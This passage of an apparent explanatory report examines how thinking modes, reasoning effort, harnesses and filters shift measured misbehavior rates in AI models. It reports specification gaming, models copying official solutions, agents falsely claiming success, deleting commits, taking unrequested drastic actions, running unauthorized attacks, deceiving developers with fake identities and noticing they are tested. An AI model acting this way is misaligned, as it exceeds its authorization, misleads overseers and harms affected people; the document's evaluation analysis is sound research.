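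The effect of thinking therefore probably depends on what each developer trained its model to do with the reasoning, so Qwen3's increases may not appear in other developers' models.

### Closed models and agents

The evidence from closed models is weaker because Latif and colleagues tested each of their three commercial models in only one configuration, which can't isolate the effect of thinking. The judge marked 2.5% to 4.3% of AILuminate responses and 3.4% to 5.5% of SORRY-Bench responses unsafe. These rates are far below Qwen3-8B's in either mode, but filters and other training could account for the difference.

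The GPT-5.5 results also show how an on-off test of a closed model could go wrong. The researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and on AILuminate the model returned nothing for 115 of the 1,200 prompts. OpenAI blocked another 96. The researchers counted all 211 as safe, although the judge had no text to read. Excluding them raises the unsafe rate from 2.5% to 3.0%.

Hidden reasoning may have used up the limit in some of the empty responses. If so, comparing thinking on and off under the same limit would make thinking look safer than it is, because more responses with thinking on would be empty and count as safe. Raising the limit and reporting missing answers and blocked requests separately would avoid this.

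None of the three Qwen3 studies compared the two modes in agents. Testers have, however, run scheming evaluations, which look for covert pursuit of a goal, on Claude Opus 4 with and without reasoning. An agent makes many decisions in a run, so thinking has more chances to change the outcome. While thinking, the agent might recall that a file is off limits, or it might plan how to read the file without being noticed. A 1.7-point difference in answers to harmful requests is weak evidence about which would happen more often.

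The switch is also harder to interpret in an agent test, because a model such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 may still reason between tool calls with thinking "off". When thinking is "on", the harness may discard the reasoning. A tester who reports an agent's misbehavior rate therefore needs to state the thinking setting, whether the model could reason between tool calls, and whether the harness returned that reasoning to the model.

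## Reasoning-effort levels and token budgets

A model with thinking on can reason for a few sentences or many pages. Testers control the amount with a token budget, such as 16,000 tokens, or an effort level, such as "high". The effort level matters most on models that always think. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it the primary control over how much Claude Opus 5.5 reasons, because callers can't turn that model's thinking off.

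### How the two controls work

A token budget is meant to cap a model's reasoning, not set its length. If a question needs only 900 tokens of reasoning, raising the budget from 2,000 to 20,000 should change little. When Qwen3's reasoning reaches the budget, its software interrupts it, and the model has to answer from an unfinished trace. Some budgets are approximate. Google's *Thinking* describes the budget for Gemini 2.5 models as a soft limit, so the number of tokens can vary.

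Models learn during training how to respond to an effort level, and developers train this in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort word in its system message. Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget on each problem, which covered the text of tool calls as well as the reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a continuous effort value and a penalty for each token.

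None of these methods defines "high" as a fixed amount of reasoning. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes Gemini 3's levels as relative guidelines.

Effort settings can affect more than reasoning. Anthropic's setting applies to every token a Claude model writes, including tool calls, and the company says that lower effort leads to fewer tool calls. OpenAI describes its setting only as guidance on how much to think, but it can also change how many actions a model takes. Sun and colleagues found that, on coding tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, its average run grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls as effort rose.

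OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a reasoning mode control. Its "pro" option makes the model do more work at the same effort level, so "GPT-5.6 at high effort" can describe two different settings.

### Current levels and defaults

The table combines documentation from Anthropic and Google, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. The Gemini entries are from August 2026. "xhigh" means extra high.

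| Model | Levels or budget | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-5.1 | none, low, medium, high | none |
| GPT-5 Pro | high | high |
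| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | low, medium, high | high |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal, low, medium, high | minimal |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 128 to 32,768 tokens | Automatic, up to 8,192 tokens |

"High" is the top level on Gemini 3.1 Pro but the third of five on GPT-6.1 Sol and the Claude models. A tester who runs all of them at "high" therefore uses the maximum for one developer and a middle setting for the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same five names that Anthropic uses, but models set to the same named level may not reason for the same length of time.

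A developer's default effort level can change between model generations. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium effort, GPT-5.1 defaulted to none, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 returned to medium. A tester who tracked misbehavior across these releases without setting the effort would have tested only GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Similarly, a request that doesn't specify an effort level runs Claude Opus 5 at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium.

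Setting the level explicitly doesn't fully solve this problem, because developers also recalibrate the levels. Anthropic warns that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5, and describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. It tells customers to retest the levels on each new model. OpenAI instead recommends that customers moving to GPT-6 keep their current level where the new model supports it, but the same level may not produce the same amount of reasoning on both models.

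Effort can also determine which other settings are available. For GPT-6 models, OpenAI tells callers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless the effort is "none". A test that runs GPT-6.1 Terra at temperature 0 with no reasoning can't keep that temperature when the effort rises to low, so any change in the misbehavior rate could come from either setting. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call tools through the Chat Completions interface only when the effort is "none", so an agent test that uses that interface has to run them without reasoning.

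The documentation describes levels mostly in words, but Sun and colleagues measured their cost. They compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every level, so that harder tasks would not inflate the figures for high effort. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents in a command-line environment, going from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by 2.51 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.04 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, it multiplied the cost by 4.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 5.34 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The difference in cost between the same two levels can therefore vary with the model and the task. These dollar costs include rereading a longer history at each step, so they don't measure reasoning alone.

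### A test of specification gaming

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) varied reasoning effort across models from several developers in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. Specification gaming means taking an action that scores well on a task's evaluation but that the developers or users did not intend. The researchers built eight settings in which a model could do this.

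| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link to a rating form more often for rude customers than for friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up an answer for a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email about a better email assistant more often than one about a better Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a sales quota by recording an invalid sale |
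| Easy coding problems | Submitting code that passes every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
| Hard coding problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer after learning that it will score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

In the data-entry setting, for instance, the model has to summarize three articles, but one file is empty. A script checks only that there are three answers of the right length. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read this script in one run and then invented a summary of the missing article.

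The researchers score the customer-service and email settings by the difference between two rates, and they count a negative difference as zero. A model that treats both cases alike can therefore get a positive score by chance, but it can't get a negative score that would offset it.

The meaning of "low" and "high" depended on the model:

| Model | Low | High | Additional condition |
|---|---|---|---|
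| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 | 2,480 tokens | 16,000 tokens | No reasoning |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,480 tokens | 16,000 tokens | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Named level "low" | Named level "high" | None |
| o3 | Named level "low" | Named level "high" | None |
| GPT-5 | Named level "low" | Named level "high" | Named level "minimal" |
| Grok 4 | No control | No control | None |

The two Google models could not both have run at named levels, because Gemini 2.5 Pro returns an error when a caller sends one.

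All six models with a reasoning-effort control gamed more often at high effort than at low. The error bars overlapped for three of them, so the increase is uncertain for those models individually. The increase across all six is better evidence of an effect, because if effort had no effect and the models' results were independent, all six would rise by chance only about 1.6% of the time. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call the overall effect weakly positive.

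Although gaming increased overall with more reasoning effort, every model had at least one setting in which it decreased. In the sales setting, the two Claude models recorded invalid sales less often with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often. The overall increase therefore depends on which settings the researchers included and on their weighting each one equally.

The condition without reasoning also breaks the pattern. Both Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rate of gaming in that condition. The rate fell when they began to reason and rose again with a larger budget. The researchers suggest two mechanisms that could have opposite effects. Reasoning may lead a model that games on instinct to reconsider, but a model that games deliberately may need reasoning to find the exploit. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model, which would fit the Claude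 results, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Effort had its strongest effect on OpenAI's models, but this could be partly because their effort was set by named levels rather than token budgets. A multiple-choice question may need fewer than 2,480 tokens of reasoning, in which case a Claude model would reason about as much under either budget. A higher named level could still make an OpenAI model reason longer about the same question. Comparing the size of the effect across developers would require knowing how many reasoning tokens each model used.

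Training had a larger effect than reasoning effort. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The gaming rate rose by 32% to 170% relative to its starting value. In three pairs, the earlier model did not reason before answering, so the increase combines the effects of training and reasoning. The fourth pair, from the OLMo 3 family, had the smallest increase, and both of its models reason before answering.

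### What effort does to the ranking

The study ranks Grok 4 as gaming the most and the two Claude models as gaming the least. It does not state which effort level the ranking used, and no single level would have put all seven models in the same condition. "High" is the default for Gemini 3 Pro but above the default for o3 and GPT-5. A budget of 16,000 tokens is nearly twice the default maximum for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

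Grok 4's ranking is the hardest to interpret because the researchers could not change how much it reasoned. If xAI built it to reason at length, some of its high gaming rate may come from effort, since more reasoning raised the rate of every model whose reasoning effort could be adjusted. The effect was mostly small, so effort alone is unlikely to explain a large gap, though nobody knows whether Grok 4 responds to effort as weakly as Gemini does or as strongly as OpenAI's models do. Grok 4, as xAI supplied it, gamed the most in these settings, but the researchers could not test whether it would game more than Claude if both reasoned equally.

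For the Claude models, the answer depends partly on whether reasoning was on. If the ranking used runs without reasoning, it would overstate how often they game in ordinary thinking mode, and their last place would be more secure. If it used runs with the small reasoning budget, their gaming rates would be somewhat higher with the larger one. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the best-matched pair from different developers because they had the same budgets, though one may use much more of its budget than the other.

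Part of the gap also depends on the prompt. In the three settings with an impossible task, the researchers tested an added instruction that let the model skip the task or stop. This strongly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models but left the others unchanged or slightly worse, so the instruction would shrink Grok 4's lead over Claude in those settings. Effort is only one of the settings that could change the ranking. All the Claude models in the ranking are also several generations old.

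### Larger and opposite effects

Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The original SWE-Bench Pro includes each repository's history, where an agent can sometimes find the official solution. Sol read the official solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. The researchers then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions stopped these attempts.

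Whether this is misbehavior depends on the judge's criteria. Engineers routinely read a repository's history, but copying the answer defeats the purpose of the test. A judge who counted it as cheating would report a rate nearly five times as high at xhigh effort as at low. A tester could produce that difference, which is large enough to reverse most rankings, by changing only the effort setting in the request.

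*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports an effect in the other direction. It measures how much more permissive a model becomes when its instructions include a mandate to pursue profit. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the mandate raised the rate of permissive decisions by about 20 percentage points at low and default effort, but by 3 points at high effort. Three models that had resisted the mandate in the main experiment (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) resisted it at every effort level.

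The paper describes this follow-up as preliminary, and the sample is small. About 420 trials covered five models, up to three effort levels and two conditions, or roughly 14 trials per combination, so two or three decisions could account for the 17-point improvement. The result is still plausible because the two studies measured different things. More reasoning can help a model notice that an instruction is pushing it toward a bad decision, and it can also help a model find a shortcut to a high score.

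### More steps in which to act

Higher effort can give an agent more chances to misbehave simply because its runs are longer. If each call independently has a chance $p$ of misbehavior, the chance of at least one instance in $m$ calls is $1-(1-p)^m$.

Longer runs alone probably don't explain why the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol read the official solution rose from 15.9% to 75.0%. A 15.9% chance of reading it in 14.7 calls implies a chance per call, $p$, of about 1.2%. At that rate, Sol would read the solution in 28% of runs of 28.4 calls. Sol also seems to have become more likely to look for existing solutions at each step. This is a rough calculation, because the call counts come only from tasks that Sol solved at every level.

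The number of steps also doesn't always rise with effort. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low". Turning reasoning off can therefore lengthen an agent's runs, perhaps because the agent tries things out instead of planning.

Agents at high effort spend many of the extra steps checking their work. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 verification steps at its lowest effort and 12.3 at its highest on Terminal-Bench tasks it passed at both. Checking might catch a harmful mistake, but Sun and colleagues describe two high-effort runs in which it didn't prevent a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its output met a numerical requirement when it did not. The open model GLM-5.2, asked to clean up a repository, also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to preserve. Each model completed the same task at lower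 effort. A judge could mark the first failure as a false claim and the second as a destructive action, even if both were honest errors. Each effort level was run only once, so these cases don't show that higher effort caused the failures.

### Cut-off answers

Higher effort can also artificially lower a misbehavior rate. Longer reasoning uses more of the limit on a response's total length, which can end the response before the model answers, and a scoring rule may count the empty answer as harmless. A reasoning budget, by contrast, can leave room for an answer.

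Suppose that a share $t$ of responses end before the answer, and that the judge marks a share $r$ of the completed answers as harmful. The recorded rate is then

$$R_{\text{recorded}} = (1-t)\,r$$

If $r$, the harmful share of completed responses, is 10% at both effort levels, but the token limit cuts off 2% of responses at low effort and 40% at high effort, the recorded rates are 9.8% and 6.0% when cut-off responses count as harmless. Higher effort looks safer only because more responses were cut off. With a limit high enough for every response to finish, the rate at high effort could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, depending on how many of the cut-off responses would have been harmful.

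Leaving out missing answers is better than counting them as safe, as Latif and colleagues did for GPT-5.5, but it can still mislead. A model probably reasons longest about the requests that are hardest to judge, so the missing answers may differ from the rest.

Partial answers cause errors in both directions. A response that stops after "Here are the steps" may look harmless because it never reaches the steps. Another may look worse than the full response would have because the limit cut off a correction at the end. In an agent test, a cut-off response can end the run before the agent reaches the action being tested.

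Testers can detect most of these cases. OpenAI marks such a response as incomplete and reports whether a length limit or a content filter stopped it. Developers recommend limits far higher than those in many safety tests. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels and using 128,000 for coding agents on Sonnet 5.5. A limit that worked at low effort may therefore be much too small for the same model at xhigh.

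### Instructions that low effort overrides

Low effort can make a model less likely to follow its system prompt. *Caution* (Mühlbacher, 2026) describes an example from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents. FutureSearch tested web research using a system prompt that told the model to reason thoroughly and specified when and how to search. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to ignore these instructions at low effort. Medium was the lowest level at which it followed them.

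Mühlbacher expected Claude's low effort setting to work like those of Gemini and OpenAI models, which he says mainly limit how much a model thinks. But it also made Claude search and cross-check less. The developers' settings may differ less than he suggests, because GPT-5.6 Sol's runs became much longer at higher effort in Sun and colleagues' tests.

His observation comes from reading records of the runs, and he gives no failure rate. The instructions also conflicted directly with the setting, since the prompt asked for thorough work but the effort level was low. Opus 4.6 might still obey a rule such as "never share customer data" at low effort, because following it takes no extra work. Rules that do take extra work, such as checking a file's owner before deleting it, are more likely to be broken. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check at low effort when an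 agent's prompt is long.

Low effort may reduce other kinds of misbehavior. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 limits its work to what the user asked for at lower effort levels. An agent that does less is less likely to change files outside its task. Lowering effort could therefore raise a model's misbehavior rate on a test of skipped safety checks and lower it on a test of unauthorized actions.

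## Products, agent harnesses and filters around the model

Testers set the effort level in their API requests. Most people instead use a model through an app such as ChatGPT or a coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code, where the company has already chosen most of the settings. The company also adds software around the model. Some of this software changes the model's input, and therefore its behavior, while the rest only controls what reaches the user.

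| Addition | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Instructions | What the model does, because it reads them along with the user's message |
| Tools | What the model does, because they let it act and return text that it then reads |
| Memory, such as saved facts or a summary of a long conversation | What the model does, because this text becomes part of its input |
| Input filter | What reaches the user, because a blocked request never gets to the model |
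| Output filter | What reaches the user, because the model has already written its answer |
| Routing | Which model answers |
| Fallback after a filter fires | Which model answers the blocked request |
| Monitoring | Nothing, unless a person or program acts on an alert |

In an agent, an output filter can also change what the model does. If the filter blocks a command halfway through a task, the model may receive an error and try another approach.

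A product can also change a model's behavior for particular users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester who sends thousands of harmful requests from one account might trigger such a flag and then measure a stricter Astra than most customers use. OpenAI also monitors all tool use in Astra's external deployment for misaligned behavior, so outsiders may never test an Astra agent without any surrounding software.

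### Routing and fallback

A product that uses routing might send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. The product's misbehavior rate is then an average over several models, and the company can change it by changing the routing rule.

Fallback has a similar effect, but only on requests that a filter stops. Anthropic's option to re-run refused Opus 5 requests on Opus 4.8 is one example. Let $f$ be the share of harmful requests that the filter stops, $r_1$ the harmful share of the main model's answers to the requests that get through, and $r_2$ the harmful share of the fallback model's answers to the stopped requests. The product's misbehavior rate is then

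$$R_{\text{product}} = (1-f)\,r_1 + f\,r_2$$

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests, and without a filter the main model would give harmful answers to 200 of them. The filter stops 500 requests, including 150 of those 200. With no fallback, 50 harmful answers remain and the rate is 5%. With fallback, an older model responds to the 500 stopped requests and gives 40 harmful answers, which raises the rate to 9%. A company might still want the fallback because filters also stop harmless requests.

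The same main model could therefore have a published rate of 20%, 5% or 9%. At 9%, a different model would have written almost half of the harmful answers. Testers can avoid this confusion by recording which model wrote each answer, if the interface reports it.

### When the product changes but the API model does not

A company can change a product's behavior within hours by editing its instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt. The weights had not changed, so a test of the same model through the API would not have shown the problem.

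The flattery that ChatGPT users complained about in April 2025 came instead from a change in the model's weights, when OpenAI released a newly trained version of GPT-4o. OpenAI first edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, then went back to the earlier version of the model. A tester using an older snapshot of GPT-4o through the API would have seen neither the problem nor the temporary fix.

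Anthropic has also used system prompts in its products to reduce sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with or praise of the user. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested models only through APIs, but wrote that recent system-prompt changes "should" reduce the impact of sycophancy for many users. They gave no measurement of this effect. They separately reported moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1, a newer model, compared with Opus 4. Someone using Anthropic's own app at the time might have benefited from both changes, while a developer who called Opus 4.1 with a different system prompt would have benefited only from the new model.

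### How much a harness can change a score

The clearest measurements of a harness's effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a capability test. It puts models in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and goals by playing. The score compares how efficiently the model and human players use their actions.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran Sol, keeping its reasoning and using compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI uses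 both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, then scored GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

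| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. Across effort levels, its scores ranged over 45 points on the Standard harness but only about 3 points on the Provider Adapter, where Astra was already close to the maximum. A tester who used only one harness could therefore misjudge how much effort matters.

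Retained reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. With effort set to "none", Astra should have had little reasoning to retain, but it still scored 61.5 points higher on the Provider Adapter. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must matter too.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a 92-point gap between the models. With Astra's best Standard score, the gap is 55 points. The other 37 points came from Astra's settings, mainly the harness.

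ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use its product settings. Those settings favor its models, but they are also closer to how customers use the models.

These figures don't measure misbehavior, so they don't show whether Astra is more likely to break a rule on one harness than on the other. But a harness that makes an agent more competent can raise its misbehavior rate if the judge counts only completed acts. Suppose a model always tries to carry out a forbidden plan with ten steps. With a 90% chance of success at each step, it completes the plan in about 35% of runs. If a better harness raises that chance to 99%, it completes the plan in about 90% of runs, even though it is no more willing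 to misbehave. Counting attempts as well as completed acts would show that the model tries equally often on both harnesses.

### Auditing a model inside its own harness

Misbehavior tests often place an agent in a harness that no customer uses. Many testers use Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of the target model's tool calls. A judge model scores the conversation. The target may infer from artificial-looking instructions and tools that it is being tested.

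*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes DISH, the Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness ("SWE" stands for software engineering). DISH runs the target model inside a real coding tool, so the target receives that tool's actual system prompt, tool definitions and reminders. It also intercepts the messages between the coding tool and the API so that the auditor can still control the user's messages and the tool results.

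The researchers tested DISH on 24 coding scenarios, 12 of them rewordings of the other 12. Most were high-stakes, such as an opportunity for the model to copy itself to another computer or pressure to sabotage a competitor. To measure realism, they showed the target model a transcript of an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time.

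| Target | Harness with DISH | Audit chosen, ordinary Petri | Audit chosen, DISH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 1% | 3% |

Realism improved for every target, but the improvement was statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Four of the five models still recognized nearly every audit when they saw it beside a real transcript. DISH also didn't reduce how often the models said during an audit that they might be in a test.

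Misbehavior changed little overall. The researchers rescaled the judges' scores for concerning behavior to run from 0 to 1. The average score changed most for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 0.31 to 0.41. It rose slightly for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. An average score of 0.41 does not mean that Gemini misbehaved in 41% of runs.

With so few scenarios, even Gemini's increase could be due to chance. The small changes also don't show that harnesses have little effect in real use. If the models could tell that both kinds of audit were artificial, the real harness may have affected their behavior less than it otherwise would.

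DISH also tests different developers' models under different conditions. Each model ran only in its own developer's harness, so Gemini 3.5 Flash was scored in Gemini CLI, and its score in Codex CLI is unknown. The judges also saw different amounts of reasoning. They could read Sonnet 4.6's full traces and summaries of Opus 4.8's, but sometimes had neither for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. A judge may miss deception that is obvious only from the reasoning.

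Ahlqvist and colleagues found that models' scores moved in opposite directions more clearly when the auditor's own messages were made more realistic. On 149 broader scenarios, this raised the concerning scores of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered GPT-5.5's. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior consisted of drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. In the more realistic audits, GPT-5.5 no longer took these actions, while Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. This change was to the scenario rather than the harness, but a harness that makes a test more realistic could plausibly also move the scores of two developers' models in opposite directions.

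Anthropic created Petri and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company. Version 3.0 separates the auditor from the target so that testers can adjust each on its own. It also has an add-on, DISH, that lets testers run the target inside Claude Code instead of giving it invented tools, so a rate "measured with Petri" may come from either setup.

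Another small test with Petri checked whether models became less aligned when they worked as coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5 faced scenarios based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and GPT-5.2 faced scenarios based on OpenAI's Model Spec. In the coding setup, where both models had a command line and could work with files, the number of flagged scenarios fell from 10 of 16 to 3 of 16 for Opus 4.5 and from 4 of 23 to 3 of 23 for GPT-5.2. The researchers also put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated social network for AI agents, where the auditor tried to manipulate it through comments. They found no violations of the eight principles they tested.

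The researchers concluded that complex harnesses don't seem to affect alignment much, but they called the results preliminary and warned that the sample was small. For cost reasons, they did not repeat their Petri runs to average out noise. The social-network test also focused on areas where Sonnet 4.5 was usually strong, so it could have missed weaknesses elsewhere.

The coding results support only the narrower conclusion that the coding setup did not make these two models worse. The overall drop from 36% to 15% would be a large effect of the settings if real. But the drop amounts to eight fewer flags, five of them from only seven scenarios about information with both harmful and harmless uses, so a larger test might not show the same drop.

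### Why testers switch filters off

A filter can stop a run before the tester learns whether the model would have behaved well or caused harm. This also matters for capability tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters. OpenAI says the purpose was to measure the model's underlying capability.

UK AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber filters when it tested GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks before the model's release. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. All the targets were simulated and outside the scope of the model's task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a completed attack. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5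 completed no attacks. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

These results are evidence that Astra sometimes attacks systems it has no permission to attack. They don't show how often an attack would succeed through OpenAI's product, whose standard safeguards are meant to block this behavior. If the filter catches a share $c$ of the attacks and has no other effect on the run, the product's rate is

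$$R_{\text{product}} = (1-c)\,R_{\text{filters off}}$$

A filter that caught 90% of Astra's attacks would reduce the rate of completed attacks from 29.2% to 2.9%. Two products could also rank differently from their models. If filters caught 95% of Astra's attacks but only 50% of Sol's, about 1.5% of runs with Astra and 3.2% of runs with Sol would end in a completed attack. These catch rates are invented, and finding the real ones would require running the same test with the filters on. Even with the real catch rates, this multiplication could give the wrong result, because a blocked agent might look for another way to attack.

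The rate measured with filters off still matters to people who use the product. An attacker may find a way around a filter, and a company can weaken or remove one without changing the model. Help Net Security also reports that UK AISI warned that containment and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. In these cases, a low rate that depends entirely on a filter gives less protection than one that comes from the model.

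The harness can still affect results when the filters are off. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a harness that replied "no" might have lowered Astra's attack rate without affecting theirs, narrowing the gap. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so the automated reply is unlikely to explain all of its attacks.

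Another reason for caution, and the main limitation according to UK AISI, is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its environment was simulated. UK AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

OpenAI reports the opposite ranking from a different test of whether models stay within their authorized scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. If Astra had them, filters could account for some of the difference. The scenarios also differed. OpenAI based its test on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, so it may have trained Astra to avoid that failure. In that case, UK AISI's test could have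 exposed a related failure that the training did not cover.

Disabling filters is easier to justify when a test measures only capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took over a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. If filters had stopped the newer models, the test would have underestimated their skill. Their success was not misbehavior, because UK AISI had given them the goal of breaking in.

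Disabling filters can also be dangerous if the test environment is not properly isolated. During the July 2026 test, the agents had live internet access to download tools. UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. UK AISI identified 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters disabled. Misbehavior rates can't be calculated from these counts alone, because one run can include several actions and a model that ran more often had more chances to misbehave. Comparing the two models would require the number of runs for each, the share that included an unauthorized action, and the filters that were active.

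## How published comparisons between developers chose their settings

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own misalignment tests on the other's public models. Bowman and colleagues reported Anthropic's results, and OpenAI published a parallel report the same day. Both companies used public APIs, and each relaxed some of its filters so they would not interrupt the other's tests. The six models tested (Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) therefore had fewer safeguards than products such as ChatGPT.

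Anthropic looked for "broad impressions" of which behaviors were present, because it had more access to its own models and more experience with them. OpenAI warned against sweeping claims for similar reasons, and neither company set out to rank the models precisely. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the model did not work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

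Two comparisons from 2026 cover more developers. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* used an updated version of the auditing tool Petri on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues used Petri to search for serious failures in models from six developers.

| Comparison | Thinking in Claude models | Thinking in other models | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
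| Anthropic's main audit, 2025 | Off | On in o3 and o4-mini; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have no thinking mode | Average scores over about 1,250 conversations |
| OpenAI's scheming tests, 2025 | On, with some extra runs off | Same as above | 13 scenarios, 100 runs each |
| Petri 2.0, 2026 | Off by default | Off by default for OpenAI; not stated for Google and xAI | 362 conversations per model |
| Summer 2026 scenarios | Not stated | Not stated | 20 runs per model in each scenario |

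### Opposite choices about thinking

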